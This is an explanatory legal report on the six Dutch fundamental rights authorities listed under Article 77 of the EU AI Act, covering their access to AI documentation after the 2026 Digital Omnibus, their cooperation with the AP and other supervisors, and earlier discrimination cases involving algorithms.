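# The Dutch fundamental rights authorities under Article 77 of the EU AI Act

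## The six Dutch bodies and how they came to be listed

Article 77 of the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act lets public bodies that already protect fundamental rights obtain documentation about certain AI systems. It also requires each member state to publish a list of those bodies. The Dutch government's list, published on 19 November 2024, has six entries: the College voor de Rechten van de Mens (the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, below "the College"), the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (the data protection authority, AP), and four office-holders or boards from the judiciary. All six existed before the AI Act, and their ordinary duties come from other laws.

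### What the AI Act regulates

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, entered into force on 1 August 2024 and takes effect in stages. *Overzicht van grondrechtenbescherming in de AI-verordening* (2025), a guide for supervisors and policymakers by the College voor de Rechten van de Mens, describes two aims of the Act, which are to improve the market for AI and support innovation, and to protect health, safety and fundamental rights against the harm AI can do.

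The AI Act sets stricter rules for AI that poses greater risks. It bans some practices, including manipulative AI and the untargeted scraping of facial images. High-risk systems, the next tier down, must meet requirements on matters such as data management and risk management. Chatbots and deepfakes are subject to transparency rules. General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Gemini, have their own rules, and the European Commission supervises them directly.

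A system can be high-risk because of the product it belongs to or because of its use. Annex I of the Act covers AI in products, such as certain machines and medical devices, that must already pass an outside inspection under EU law. Annex III, the only one of the two that Article 77 concerns, lists eight areas of use. The cabinet counted about thirty separate uses within those areas in the Ministerie van Economische Zaken en Klimaat's *Nieuwe Commissievoorstellen en initiatieven van de lidstaten van de Europese Unie* (2026), a letter to parliament of 20 April 2026. The uses include recruitment, assessment in education, access to public benefits, policing, border control and the administration of justice.

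Two kinds of public body may examine the same high-risk system. A market surveillance authority enforces the AI Act, while a fundamental rights authority enforces other law, which predates the Act and still applies. If an employer uses an AI system to sift job applications, the market surveillance authority would check whether the provider, the company that developed the system and sells it under its own name, had met the Act's requirements, and whether the employer, as deployer, was using it as the Act prescribes. The College would assess whether the sifting discriminates under equal treatment law. The AP, in its data protection role, would assess whether the employer may process the applicants' data in this way. The system and its use could comply with the AI Act and still breach equal treatment or data protection law.

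The *Eindadvies Inrichting AI toezicht Nederland* (2024) makes a similar distinction. The RDI, the inspectorate for digital infrastructure, wrote this final advice on AI supervision with the AP. The advice uses "market surveillance authority" only for the role that the Act defines, and "sector- or domain-specific supervisors" for bodies that deal with AI under a mandate they already have.

### The list of 19 November 2024

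The *Lijst met vastgestelde autoriteiten ter bescherming van de grondrechten* (2024) groups the six bodies under three headings: fundamental rights in the broad sense of the EU Charter, data protection law, and supervision of judicial tasks.

| Body | Ordinary work | Capacity on the list |
|---|---|---|
| College voor de Rechten van de Mens | Human rights research, advice and education; opinions in discrimination cases | National human rights institute and equality body |
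| Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP) | Enforcement of data protection law | Supervisor under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the EU directive on data protection in law enforcement |
| Procurator general at the Supreme Court (Hoge Raad) | Heads the office that gives the Supreme Court independent advisory opinions | Supervisor of data protection in judicial work |
| Chair of the Administrative Jurisdiction Division of the Council of State (Raad van State) | Heads the highest general administrative court | Same |
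| Board of the Centrale Raad van Beroep | Runs the highest court for social security cases | Same |
| Board of the College van Beroep voor het bedrijfsleven | Runs the highest administrative court for economic regulation, such as competition and telecoms | Same |

The College has by far the widest remit. It told the Senate that its statutory task is to guard, protect and promote human rights in the Netherlands, including the Caribbean Netherlands (College voor de Rechten van de Mens, *Inbreng voor de deskundigenbijeenkomst Nederlandse Digitaliseringsstrategie*, 2026). In a May 2026 paper for parliament, the College voor de Rechten van de Mens (2026) said its work includes research, advice to government and parliament, public information, human rights education and international reporting. It also assesses individual complaints of discrimination, for instance under the General Equal Treatment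 Act (Algemene wet gelijke behandeling).

That last power has a gap. The College, which the cabinet listed for all fundamental rights, asked for an additional power to investigate discriminatory acts by government. It made the request in a press release, *College becomes fundamental rights supervisor Artificial Intelligence* (2025), where its name is translated as "Human Rights Board". The press release also cites the childcare allowance affair, a scandal over the treatment of parents who received childcare benefit, as a warning of what algorithms can do to human rights. That affair is the best-known Dutch case, and it arose from government decisions about citizens.

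The AP's entry is narrower, but the AP has enforcement powers. Even without the AI Act, it can intervene under the GDPR when an organisation processes personal data for an algorithm, or by using one, in a way that is unlawful, unfair or opaque.

### Why judicial bodies appear

The list includes four judicial bodies, alongside a human rights institute and the privacy regulator (AP), because of an exception in data protection law. Article 55(3) of the GDPR bars data protection authorities from supervising courts that process personal data in their judicial capacity, and Article 45(2) of the law enforcement directive contains a parallel rule. A regulator with the power to order a court to change how it handles a case file could influence the case. The exception covers only judicial work, so the AP still supervises a court's processing of payroll data.

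Courts must obey data protection law when they decide cases, so somebody within the judiciary has to check that they do. In the Netherlands, the procurator general, the chair of the Administrative Jurisdiction Division and the two court boards have that task. The government had decided that supervisors of EU data protection law belong on the list, so it could hardly leave these four out. Their inclusion matters in practice because Annex III covers AI systems that help judges research and interpret facts and law.

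The cabinet wants to handle complaints under the AI Act itself similarly. Under Article 8.7 of the implementation bill, the *Uitvoeringswet verordening artificiële intelligentie*, anyone who believes that a court has infringed the Act in its judicial work could ask the procurator general to bring the matter before the Supreme Court for investigation. The procedure would not cover the content of a judgment.

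The four judicial bodies are listed only for data protection. If a court used an AI system that treated one group of litigants worse than another, the complaint would be about discrimination, which suggests that the College would handle it. The College's entry covers the whole Charter and makes no exception for courts, but neither the list nor the cabinet's letters explain how far the College could go in examining a tool that judges use to decide cases.

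### How the ministries drew up the list

On 16 May 2024 the AP and the RDI delivered their second interim advice on AI supervision, which the cabinet had commissioned and other supervisors had helped prepare. They recommended two bodies, the College and the AP.

In its *Position Paper Grondrechtentoezicht AI* (2024), written in September for a parliamentary round table, the College voor de Rechten van de Mens gave conditional support to a division in which it would cover fundamental rights broadly and the AP would cover data protection. It wanted supervision to extend to every right in the Charter, including social rights and legal protection, and to start before complaints came in. It also wanted a clear division of labour with the other authorities, and extra staff and money. It wrote that limited one-off funds would be enough to prepare in 2025, but that funding would have to be structural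 from 2026.

The Netherlands missed the deadline of 2 November 2024 that Article 77(2) set for listing these bodies. *Akkoord gevraagd op Kamerbrief inzake vaststelling van autoriteiten* (2024), an internal note from the Ministerie van Economische Zaken, explains that it took longer than expected to work out which bodies qualify under Union law. In the note, dated 11 November, officials asked the minister to sign the letter to parliament. The Act refers to EU obligations that protect fundamental rights but doesn't list the legislation that contains them, so the Dutch government had to decide which laws counted before it could identify who enforced them.

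The interior and justice ministries, which are responsible for the legislation in question, consulted the bodies concerned and made an inventory of those that had to be on the list in any event. The inventory was therefore a minimum, not a full survey. The other ministries then gave their views on it. Meanwhile the Commission had given the Netherlands a few extra weeks. Article 77(2) does not provide for an extension, so the Commission was probably tolerating the delay rather than setting a new legal deadline.

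The list came out seventeen days late, as an annex to the Ministerie van Economische Zaken's *Nieuwe Commissievoorstellen en initiatieven van de lidstaten van de Europese Unie* (2024), a letter to the lower house of parliament. The cabinet was to send the list to the Commission on the same day. The Minister of Economic Affairs signed the letter first because he coordinated the implementation of the Act. The state secretaries for digitalisation and for justice also signed because they were responsible for the list. They all wrote that they had largely followed the supervisors' advice. The list differed from that advice by including the four judicial bodies. The letter included no promise of the money that the College had asked for.

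Some other governments took much longer. Italy and Hungary still had no list in May 2025, according to Commission data reported in *Italy and Hungary fail to appoint fundamental rights bodies under AI Act* (Kroet, 2025). Many states, however, had met the deadline or had at least disclosed part of their lists, according to Paolucci's *Fundamental Rights Authorities and the AI Act*.

### Legal status and later changes

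Under the Act as adopted in 2024, a fundamental rights authority is a national public body that enforces EU rules on fundamental rights, such as the ban on discrimination, or supervises compliance with them, when someone uses an Annex III system. Article 77(2), in the English text that the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, requires each member state to "identify" these bodies, publish the list, notify it to the Commission and the other member states, and keep it up to date. By contrast, states must establish or designate their market surveillance authorities, which means choosing who will do a new job.

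The cabinet reads the provision in the same way. In April 2026 the Ministerie van Economische Zaken en Klimaat wrote that a body's status as a fundamental rights authority follows from Article 77 and from the legislation that gives the body its supervisory powers. On this reading, the list records a status that a body already has. The College had offered in 2024 to take on "extra tasks" under conditions, but strictly speaking it had nothing to accept or refuse, because its existing mandate already made it a fundamental rights authority. By the same reasoning, a body that met the definition but was missing from the list could argue that it had the powers anyway. A company might still refuse to hand over documents to an unlisted body, so the list matters more in practice than its legal status suggests.

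Member states have also found it easier to recognise existing bodies than to designate new supervisors. According to an overview by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation that tracks the Act, all 27 had named their fundamental rights authorities by 17 June 2026, but only nine had designated both the market surveillance and the notifying authorities that the Act requires. Notifying authorities approve the bodies that certify AI systems. The lists of fundamental rights authorities range from one body in Hungary and Latvia to twenty in Belgium, Germany and Spain. Some of this variation must come from how states are organised, since a federal state may have a data protection authority for each region. It also suggests that governments interpret the definition differently.

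The Dutch list is provisional. In November 2024 the cabinet called it a "living document" and said it was still examining whether other bodies belonged on it. Under Article 2.4 of the implementation bill, the Minister of the Interior would carry out Article 77(2) and so keep the list up to date. The bill names most of the market surveillance authorities, but for the fundamental rights authorities it only refers to Article 77. The minister could therefore add a body without asking parliament to amend the law.

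The bill is some way from adoption. When the cabinet opened the public consultation in April 2026, the bill still needed advice from the Council of State and approval by both houses of parliament. In the Tweede Kamer's *Inbreng verslag van een schriftelijk overleg* (2026), a set of written questions about the April letter, members of several parties asked what the delay would mean for enforcement. The delay has little effect on the list, because the AI Act applies directly in every member state, the six bodies are already at work, and the government published the list in 2024 without a national law.

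The cabinet named the same six bodies again in April 2026, adding the word "vooralsnog" (for the time being), and in June the Future of Life Institute counted six Dutch authorities on the Commission's consolidated list. No later amendment is known. The timetable, however, has changed. In 2024 the cabinet expected the six bodies' first tasks to take effect on 2 August 2026, when the rules for high-risk systems were due to start. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an EU regulation of 8 July 2026, postponed those rules. *AP waarschuwt* (Monterie, 2026) reported that from December 2027 certain organisations will have to carry out a test before they use a high-risk system.

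## What the listed bodies can demand, and from whom

The EU legislature rewrote Article 77 on 8 July 2026, a few weeks before the article began to apply. Under the original text, the College could have asked the maker of a hiring tool for its documentation. It must now ask the market surveillance authority, which obtains the documents if it does not already have them.

### The two versions of Article 77(1)

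*Article 77. Powers of authorities protecting fundamental rights* (Vogiatzoglou and Drechsler, 2025) reprints and analyses the 2024 text of the article. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2026) replaced the article's first paragraph and added paragraphs 1a and 1b.

| | 2024 text | 2026 text |
|---|---|---|
| What a body can see | Documentation that exists because of the Act | Information or documentation that exists because of the Act |
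| Which AI systems | High-risk systems in Annex III | No limit stated |
| Whom it asks | Not stated | The market surveillance authority |
| Condition | Access is necessary for its mandate | Same |
| Form | Accessible language and format | Accessible language, machine-readable, by electronic means |
| Duty towards the market surveillance authority | Inform it of each request | Cooperate closely and give mutual assistance |

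The 2024 text did not specify who should receive a body's request, but it required the body to inform the market surveillance authority of any request. That duty would make little sense if every request went to that authority anyway, so the natural reading was that a body could send requests directly to a provider or deployer.

Under the new paragraph 1a, the market surveillance authority must grant access. Where necessary, it must request the material from the provider or deployer without undue delay. The paragraph does not specify a number of days.

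The new paragraph 1 is badly drafted. It refers to documentation "created or maintained from the relevant market surveillance authority", which could be read as covering only the authority's own files. Paragraph 1a makes that reading hard to defend, because the authority would not need to ask a company for papers the authority had written itself. The better reading is that a listed body may see any record made under the Act by asking the authority for it. The added word "information" probably also covers some of the authority's own material, such as findings from an inspection.

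Dropping the limit to Annex III widens access and perhaps lets more bodies qualify. Vogiatzoglou and Drechsler had criticised the limit because AI outside Annex III can also violate rights. A body may now ask about a medical device, for example, or request the assessment that a provider must write when it decides that its system is not high-risk despite being used in an Annex III area. However, according to the consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), only a few articles of the Act apply to products in Section B of Annex I, and Article 77 is still not among them. These products now include machinery, which the Omnibus moved into that section.

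### The dispute over the new route

The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), the proposal that started the revision, presented the change as a clarification that would strengthen cooperation between the two kinds of authority. The proposal's wider aim was to reduce administrative burdens, and the Commission estimated that the whole package would save €297.2 million to €433.2 million. The Commission did not carry out an impact assessment because it considered the amendments technical.

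A single contact point makes practical sense. Without one, a company that sells the same software in Belgium, Germany and Spain, which each list twenty bodies, could receive sixty requests for the same file. A market surveillance authority may already have the file, and it knows what a complete one looks like, which a small equality body may not. The Parliament and the Council kept the Commission's model and added in a recital that authorities should avoid overlapping supervision and inconsistent interpretations.

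In March 2026, while the proposal was still under negotiation, Equinet and ENNHRI, the European networks of equality bodies and human rights institutes, objected to it in a joint statement on behalf of more than 60 authorities. The College voor de Rechten van de Mens forwarded the statement to the Senate with its *Inbreng College op mondeling overleg Omnibus Digitaal en Omnibus AI* (2026). The networks expected delays, and feared that market surveillance authorities would filter information and that access would depend on another regulator's capacity and willingness to act. They also saw a possible conflict with Article 8 of Directive 2024/1499, under which equality bodies must have effective rights to the information they need to establish discrimination.

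Rick Lawson, who chairs the College, added in a letter to parliament that the change would burden the market surveillance authorities too, and could needlessly strain their relations with the fundamental rights authorities. He cited concerns about inefficiency from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), in which the national data protection authorities sit, and the European Data Protection Supervisor. In its own summary, however, the EDPB supported a central point of contact to increase efficiency and wanted the role of the market surveillance authorities clarified. CADE's *EU data protection bodies outline concerns ahead of Parliament debate* reports that the two bodies also wanted the independence and powers of data protection authorities to remain unaffected.

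The legislature addressed part of this criticism. The Commission's recital had only required the market surveillance authority to respond to requests. Recital 36 of the adopted text adds "without undue delay" and confirms that fundamental rights authorities keep any power under other EU or national law to demand information directly from companies. A recital cannot create rights, but Article 77(1) now provides that the article does not affect the bodies' existing powers or independence.

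EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint paper by digital rights organisations, still called the result disappointing. EDRi accepted that the recital was better than a text that blocked direct access, but objected that the AI Act itself no longer provides such access. The objection is fair, because Recital 36 preserves existing powers without creating any, so how much it helps a body depends on the powers that body already has under national law. Vogiatzoglou and Drechsler point out that the powers of equality bodies vary immensely across the EU.

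It is also unclear who decides whether access is "necessary". The Irish Human Rights and Equality Commission (IHREC) argued in its *Letter to Department of Enterprise Tourism and Employment* that the 2024 text did not require a body to give reasons for a request, and that an EU interpretative note should not add such a requirement. The 2026 text does not add one either. But a market surveillance authority that has to judge necessity will want to know what the inquiry is about, and the body might not want to tell it. How long authorities take to answer, and how often they question a request, would show whether the critics were right, but neither can be measured until there are documents to request.

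### What the College and the AP can demand directly

The change does less harm in the Netherlands than the critics' general argument suggests. The College's own statute, the Wet College voor de rechten van de mens, allows it to require the information and documents it reasonably needs for its work, and the recipient must in principle comply. When it investigates a discrimination complaint, it can therefore ask an employer for selection criteria, scores and correspondence without involving a market surveillance authority.

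The College's power has practical limits. The employer may have bought the software without seeing the test results, and the provider may be a company abroad that was not party to the complaint. A market surveillance authority can pursue that provider under EU product rules. A demand for documents about a benefits system may also not lead to a ruling, because of the gap in the College's powers over government.

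The AP is in a stronger position. Under Article 58(1) of the GDPR, it can order controllers (organisations that decide how to use personal data) and processors (those that handle the data for them) to supply any information it requires. It can also obtain access to personal data, premises and equipment. Vogiatzoglou and Drechsler note that the EU Court of Justice has confirmed these powers are extensive. They cover a provider that trains its model on personal data or hosts the applicants' files, but may not cover one that only supplies software for the employer to run on its own computers. In that case, the AP would also need Article 77.

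### Which documents, and from when

Three kinds of record matter most:

- **Technical file.** The provider must draw this up before it puts a high-risk system on the market. The file describes the design, the data and the tests, including the measures used to detect potentially discriminatory effects.
- **Logs.** The system must record events automatically while it runs. Providers and deployers must keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law sets a different period.
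- **Fundamental rights impact assessment.** Certain deployers must write this before first use, to identify who could be harmed and what they will do about it. The duty covers public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and users of some credit and insurance systems. An ordinary private employer does not have to write one.

The critics' point about delay has some merit, because logs need only be kept for six months. If someone complains four months after a rejection, the College has about two months to identify the system and secure the logs. It would be wise to use its own powers to ask the employer immediately to preserve them.

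Article 77 has applied since 2 August 2026, but the duties to create these three records do not apply until 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for high-risk systems in Annex I products. So for about sixteen months, the Dutch bodies have a right of access to records that mostly do not have to exist yet.

Many older systems will remain exempt after that. Under Article 111(2), the Act applies to operators of high-risk systems on the market before those dates only if the design later changes significantly. Recital 39 extends this exemption to every unit of the same type and model, as long as the provider lawfully sold or put into service at least one before the deadline. A recruitment tool first sold in November 2027 could therefore stay on sale for years without a technical file. EDRi warns that this gives providers a reason to launch early. Providers and deployers of systems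 intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design has not changed.

A body must also know that a system exists before it can ask about it. Vogiatzoglou and Drechsler observe that providers must notify market surveillance authorities of certain problems, but not fundamental rights authorities. They wonder whether the powers will therefore remain hypothetical. The duty to exchange information in the new paragraph 1b could help if market surveillance authorities pass on warnings without waiting for a request.

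### Testing and confidentiality

If the documents are not enough to establish whether someone has infringed fundamental rights law, a body can ask the market surveillance authority under Article 77(3) to organise a technical test of the high-risk system. The body must give reasons for its request, and the authority must then organise the test within a reasonable time and closely involve the body. The Omnibus left Article 77(3) unchanged.

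The Act does not define the test that a body can request under Article 77(3). Vogiatzoglou and Drechsler note that the provision does not refer to the Act's rules on testing in real-world conditions, and infer that a body may ask for any kind of test. On that reading, the two authorities could ask for a hiring tool to be tested on invented applications, or an exam monitor on photographs of people with different skin tones. Article 77 does not specify who pays for the test.

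Article 77(4) applies the confidentiality rules in Article 78 to everything a body obtains in this way. These rules protect trade secrets, source code and public security, among other things. Vogiatzoglou and Drechsler warn that they could stop a body from sharing important information with civil society. In an individual case, a complainant will want to respond to the evidence against her, but the College may have to withhold part of a technical file or give her only a summary.

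The restrictions are tightest for the police and for immigration and asylum authorities. When these authorities are the providers of certain high-risk systems, the technical file must stay on their premises, and only market surveillance staff with security clearance may see it. The College may then have to rely on the market surveillance authority's account of the file.

### Who can penalise a refusal

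The College cannot fine a company that withholds documents, but it can draw conclusions from the company's withholding them, and it can go to court over discriminatory conduct. Under the GDPR, the AP can fine an organisation up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for denying the AP access it is entitled to.

The market surveillance authority is responsible for penalties relating to requests under Article 77. The new route has an advantage that the critics overlooked, because it brings misleading answers within the scope of the AI Act's fines. The Act provides for fines of up to €7.5 million or 1% of turnover for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to a "national competent authority". In the definitions that Osborne Clarke reproduces, that term covers market surveillance and notifying authorities, but not fundamental rights authorities. A misleading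 answer sent straight to the College would therefore not have been covered.

Article 99 also requires member states to set penalties for any infringement of the Act by operators, which should cover an outright refusal. The Netherlands intends to set these penalties through the implementation bill, so the threat of a penalty will remain weak until parliament passes it. Article 77 provides no penalty for a market surveillance authority that is slow or unwilling.

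### Did the College need such access in earlier cases?

Two of the College's rulings on algorithms show how much it can do without Article 77. The outcome of both depended on the burden of proof. Under Dutch equal treatment law, a complainant must first present facts that suggest discrimination. The other party must then prove that it did not discriminate.

The first case concerned Proctorio, software that the Vrije Universiteit in Amsterdam used to monitor students during online exams. Robin Pocornie, a Black student, complained that it had repeatedly failed to detect her face. In an interim ruling in December 2022, the College presumed discrimination, based on her experience and on research showing that face detection often works less well on darker skin. The university had not shown that the software worked equally well for her, and the College gave it time to produce evidence. In October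 2023, after examining data about her exam sessions, the College concluded that the software had not disadvantaged her. But it found that the university had handled her complaint carelessly.

At the interim stage, the case lacked evidence of how often the software failed to find a face, broken down by skin tone. Such evidence belongs in a technical file. The university was the deployer and depended on its supplier for much of what it could prove. Access to the file could have shortened the case and shown whether the software worked less well for darker-skinned students in general, which data about one student cannot establish. Annex III now covers AI that monitors students for cheating.

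In the second case, campaigners complained about how Facebook distributed job advertisements. Global Witness had placed test advertisements and found that Facebook showed some jobs, such as receptionist, mostly to women and others, such as mechanic, mostly to men. The College ruled in February 2025 that Meta had discriminated on grounds of sex. The test results justified a presumption of discrimination, which Meta had to rebut and did not. The College therefore did not need to know how the algorithm chose its audience.

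Under the AI Act, a request about a system like Meta's could well go to the European Commission's AI Office. The Omnibus gives that office exclusive supervision of AI systems embedded in very large online platforms, with the same role as a market surveillance authority. It also limits the use of information gathered with the office's investigative powers to the purposes of the AI Act. The College would want to use the material to apply equal treatment law, so a company could argue that the AI Office may not hand it over. The likely answer is that access under Article 77 is itself one of the Act's purposes, but no court has decided the point.

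The rulings suggest that access matters most where a complainant cannot collect evidence of a pattern. Global Witness could buy advertisements and count who saw them, but a rejected job applicant usually sees only her own rejection. The EU Court of Justice held in *Meister* (2012) that such an applicant has no right to learn whom the employer hired, although a refusal to disclose anything may count against the employer.

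### A rejected applicant's complaint

Suppose that in 2029 a woman with a Moroccan surname applies for an accounting job at a private company and is rejected within two minutes. She applies again with the same CV under a Dutch surname and gets an interview. The company ranks applicants with software it bought from a provider that first put it on the market in 2028.

She complains to the College. The two applications may be enough to raise a presumption of discrimination, which the employer would then have to disprove. The College uses its own powers to ask the employer for the ranking, the settings, the logs and the instructions for use. The employer hands these over but does not know how the provider tested the software.

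The College then asks the market surveillance authority for the technical file, explaining that it needs the test results to decide whether surnames affect the ranking. The authority does not have the file, so it requests a copy from the provider and passes that on to the College. There is no fundamental rights impact assessment to ask for, because the employer is an ordinary private company.

The file contains tests for differences by sex and age, but none by ethnic origin. The College therefore cannot tell whether the software or something else caused the rejection, so it makes a reasoned request for a test. The market surveillance authority and the College run 1,000 invented CVs through the software twice, changing only the surname. If the software recommends 300 for interview under Dutch surnames and 210 under Moroccan ones, the employer will find it very hard to rebut the presumption.

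The College can then give a non-binding opinion that the employer discriminated. The market surveillance authority can examine whether the provider broke the AI Act's rules on data and bias. Without waiting for the College, the AP could investigate whether the employer rejected her through an unlawful automated decision.

If the provider had first sold the software in 2027 and never significantly changed its design, the Act would not have required a technical file. The College would still have the two applications, the employer's records and the rule on the burden of proof.

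## How the listed bodies relate to the AP and the RDI as AI supervisors

Since July 2026, listed bodies have had to request documents under Article 77 through a market surveillance authority. The Netherlands plans to have ten such authorities. The AP would supervise most of the uses in Annex III, so the College would usually have to ask the AP, which is also a listed body.

### Where a request from the College would go

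The table follows Article 2.2 of the implementation bill, the *Uitvoeringswet verordening artificiële intelligentie*, and the letter to parliament in which the Staatssecretaris van Economische Zaken en Klimaat (2026) explained it. The last row comes from the Omnibus.

| AI system | Authority the College would ask |
|---|---|
| Biometrics, education, employment, public benefits, emergency calls, policing, migration, elections | AP |
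| Critical infrastructure | RDI or the transport inspectorate (ILT), depending on the sector |
| Credit scoring, pricing of life and health insurance | AFM (financial conduct supervisor) or DNB (central bank) for financial services, AP for the rest |
| Systems of the courts | Procurator general at the Supreme Court |
| Systems of the Council of State's Administrative Jurisdiction Division | The division's chair |
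| Products such as medical devices, toys and radio equipment | The inspectorate that already supervises the product |
| Systems that a provider builds on its own general-purpose model, or that form part of a very large online platform | EU AI Office, with exceptions |

The boundaries are least clear in finance. A minister would decide by regulation which companies fall under which supervisor, and the banking association NVB has asked for a clearer division of tasks. Annex III covers AI that helps settle disputes out of court, but Article 2.2 assigns a supervisor only to the systems of the courts and the Council of State. If a private complaints board used such a tool, the College would not know which supervisor to ask.

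The RDI is not a fundamental rights authority, because it does not enforce EU law that protects those rights. It would supervise AI in radio equipment and in part of the critical infrastructure. The bill names the Minister of Economic Affairs for this role, and the RDI acts on the minister's behalf. The RDI would also be the single point of contact for the European Commission and for anyone in the Netherlands with a question about AI supervision, so a listed body unsure which authority to approach could start there.

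The AI Office supervises providers that build a system on their own general-purpose model. The exceptions are Annex I products, critical infrastructure, the administration of justice, and certain systems provided by police, border authorities and financial institutions. The Office supervises a deployer only if the deployer is also the provider or belongs to the same group. If a large AI company sold a recruitment tool based on its own model, the College would have to go to the AI Office for the technical file and to the AP for the Dutch employer's logs.

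If the AP had good reason to suspect that this company was breaking the AI Act, it could ask the AI Office to investigate. Under the Omnibus, the request would go through the single point of contact, and the AI Office would have up to four months to say whether it would act. A College investigation that depended on the outcome could take much longer.

### What the supervisors must tell the listed bodies

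Information also has to reach the listed bodies. Suppose a municipality uses an AI system to decide which benefit recipients to check for errors, and the system selects single mothers far more often than others. The case could come to the College under four provisions of the AI Act.

Under Article 73(7), a market surveillance authority that receives a report of a serious incident must inform the listed bodies if the incident infringes EU law protecting fundamental rights. Providers normally have fifteen days to report. This partly addresses Vogiatzoglou and Drechsler's worry that fundamental rights authorities would not hear about problems. However, the provider must first recognise the incident as an infringement. It would have to judge whether the system's preference for single mothers is unlawful, which is the same question the College would have to answer, and a provider in doubt has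 a reason not to report.

Under Article 79(2), a market surveillance authority with sufficient reason to think that an AI system presents a risk must evaluate it, even without a report from the provider. If the authority identifies risks to fundamental rights, it must inform the relevant listed bodies and cooperate fully with them. The provider and deployer must also cooperate with those bodies "as necessary". Under Article 3.7 of the bill, the authority could fine them up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for failing to do so. During an evaluation, the College would therefore be entitled to cooperation from the company itself, which the revised Article 77 no longer gives it.

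The municipality's system might meet every requirement of the AI Act and still put fundamental rights at risk. Article 82(1) covers such high-risk systems. The authority must consult the relevant listed body before finding that a compliant system still poses a risk, and can then require the provider or deployer to remove the risk. The authority does not have to follow the College's advice, but it would find it hard to explain why it ignored the national equality body on a question of discrimination.

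The new Article 77(1b) sets a broader and vaguer general duty to cooperate and exchange information. The College could ask the AP whether it had received other complaints about the same software, and the AP could ask the College whether a difference in treatment might be justified. The duty has no deadlines, and it binds the College too, so it will take up some of the College's staff time.

Providers supervised by the AI Office report incidents to that office instead. It passes the information to the market surveillance authority in the country where the provider or its representative is based. If that country is Ireland, the Dutch authorities may not be the first to hear of harm in the Netherlands. The rule in Article 73(7) also applies to the AI Office, but the Omnibus does not specify which countries' listed bodies it must inform.

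### Protocols and data sharing

Chapter 5 of the bill would put these duties into practice through cooperation agreements. Under Article 5.1, the market surveillance and notifying authorities would have to sign a cooperation protocol that includes agreements on interpreting the Act's terms as uniformly as possible. Article 5.3(1) would require the listed bodies to make agreements with each other and with those authorities, as far as their tasks under the Act require. The protocols under both articles would have to be published in the Staatscourant, the government gazette.

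The rules on data exchange are narrower. Article 5.3(2) allows the listed bodies to exchange information, including personal data, "met elkaar" (with each other). Article 5.3(1) mentions the listed bodies and the competent authorities separately, so "each other" in the second paragraph most naturally refers only to the listed bodies. Article 5.1(2) covers only exchange among the competent authorities, so neither provision appears to cover exchange between the two groups.

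Article 5.2 allows market surveillance authorities and other public bodies to share information with each other, but only if a minister has designated both by regulation and the other body investigates crimes or supervises compliance with the law. It is debatable whether the College counts as such a supervisor, because its opinions are not binding.

The gap matters more for information that nobody has requested, and for what the College might want to send, than for documents the College requests, because its right to those comes directly from Article 77. A complaint file may contain a person's ethnic origin or health data. The College could share the file with the AP as a fellow listed body, but the bill would give it no clear basis for sending the file to the transport inspectorate. Article 77(1b) requires exchange where necessary, but this general duty to cooperate is a weak basis for sharing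 sensitive data.

Confidentiality rules in financial supervision could add another obstacle. In its feasibility test, *Uitvoeringstoets inzake Uitvoeringswet AI-verordening* (2026), the AFM points out that its existing laws impose stricter confidentiality than general administrative law, and asks for the stricter regime to apply under the AI Act too. Article 8.8 of the bill would let the AFM and DNB pass certain confidential information to the AP, but does not mention the College. The AFM also objects that the bill gives it no power to publish warnings and sanctions. Without publication, the College would depend even more on the authorities telling it what they had found.

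The simplest solution would be to add the competent authorities to Article 5.3(2). The government has to revise the article anyway, because it drafted the bill before the EU adopted the Omnibus. Article 5.3 refers to Article 77(1) and (3), but not to the new paragraphs 1a and 1b.

Article 5.4 makes the minister and the AP responsible for coordinating supervision. They may build up expertise and technical infrastructure and share these with the other market surveillance authorities. The College voor de Rechten van de Mens is not among the intended users, although it wrote in its 2025 guide that supervisors, too, must be able to assess risks to fundamental rights adequately. The College could ask for help under Article 77(1b), but it would be sensible to include the listed bodies in Article 5.4 as well. The coordinators would have no power to settle disputes between authorities. In written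 questions from the Tweede Kamer, JA21 members asked which supervisor would take the lead when powers overlap. The bill contains no general rule on this.

### The AP's two roles

The AP would take on most of the market surveillance alongside its data protection role. The cabinet argues that most areas in Annex III have no obvious existing supervisor, and that if they were divided among several inspectorates, each would need new powers and its own AI expertise. It adds that the AP already works across sectors and knows the GDPR, and that the Act sets strict independence requirements for supervising AI in policing, migration and elections.

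The cabinet nevertheless wants AI supervision within the AP to be independent of GDPR supervision and equal to it. This makes sense because the AI Act also covers safety and discrimination and aims to support innovation, so an organisation that approached every case as a privacy problem would neglect some of its duties. Companies that fear a GDPR fine may also hesitate to be open with the AP. That could be a problem in the planned regulatory sandbox, where the authorities advise developers on how to comply.

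But an AI Act investigation of a hiring tool would involve the same data as a GDPR investigation of it, and often the same documents. The cabinet chose the AP partly for its GDPR expertise, which would be harder to use if the two kinds of investigation were strictly separated.

Article 6.1 of the bill is a compromise. One board member, other than the chair, would be responsible for the AI Act, and the AP could take a decision under the Act only if that member voted for it. The AP would also have to separate the staff who work on the AI Act from its other staff, except in support services such as personnel and finance.

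The board member could veto an AI decision, but the article would not stop colleagues from voting down a measure that the member wanted. The arrangement would therefore do more to protect companies from AI decisions driven only by privacy concerns than to protect AI supervision from neglect. Members of the CDA party asked how the separate position would work in practice.

Article 6.2 raises another question of independence because it would let the Minister of Economic Affairs issue policy rules on how the AP applies the chapters on innovation and cooperation. The rules could not cover high-risk systems in areas such as policing, migration and justice, so the minister could influence how the AP shares information with the College about a recruitment tool but not about a police system. The rules also could not override Article 77, which is EU law.

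The AP's data protection staff would sometimes need documents that their colleagues in AI supervision hold. Article 77 gives them a right to those documents, but the AP cannot sign a protocol with itself. The bill separates the two groups of staff but does not set out how documents should pass between them. An internal procedure would solve this, and the AP should publish it, because companies will want to know when a document supplied under the AI Act can be used in a GDPR investigation.

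The AP's double role is an advantage for the College, because the AP knows from its own work why a fundamental rights authority needs documents. The AFM or the transport inspectorate may not. The risk is that the AP answers requests from its own data protection staff first. Comparing its response times for those requests and for the College's would show whether this happens.

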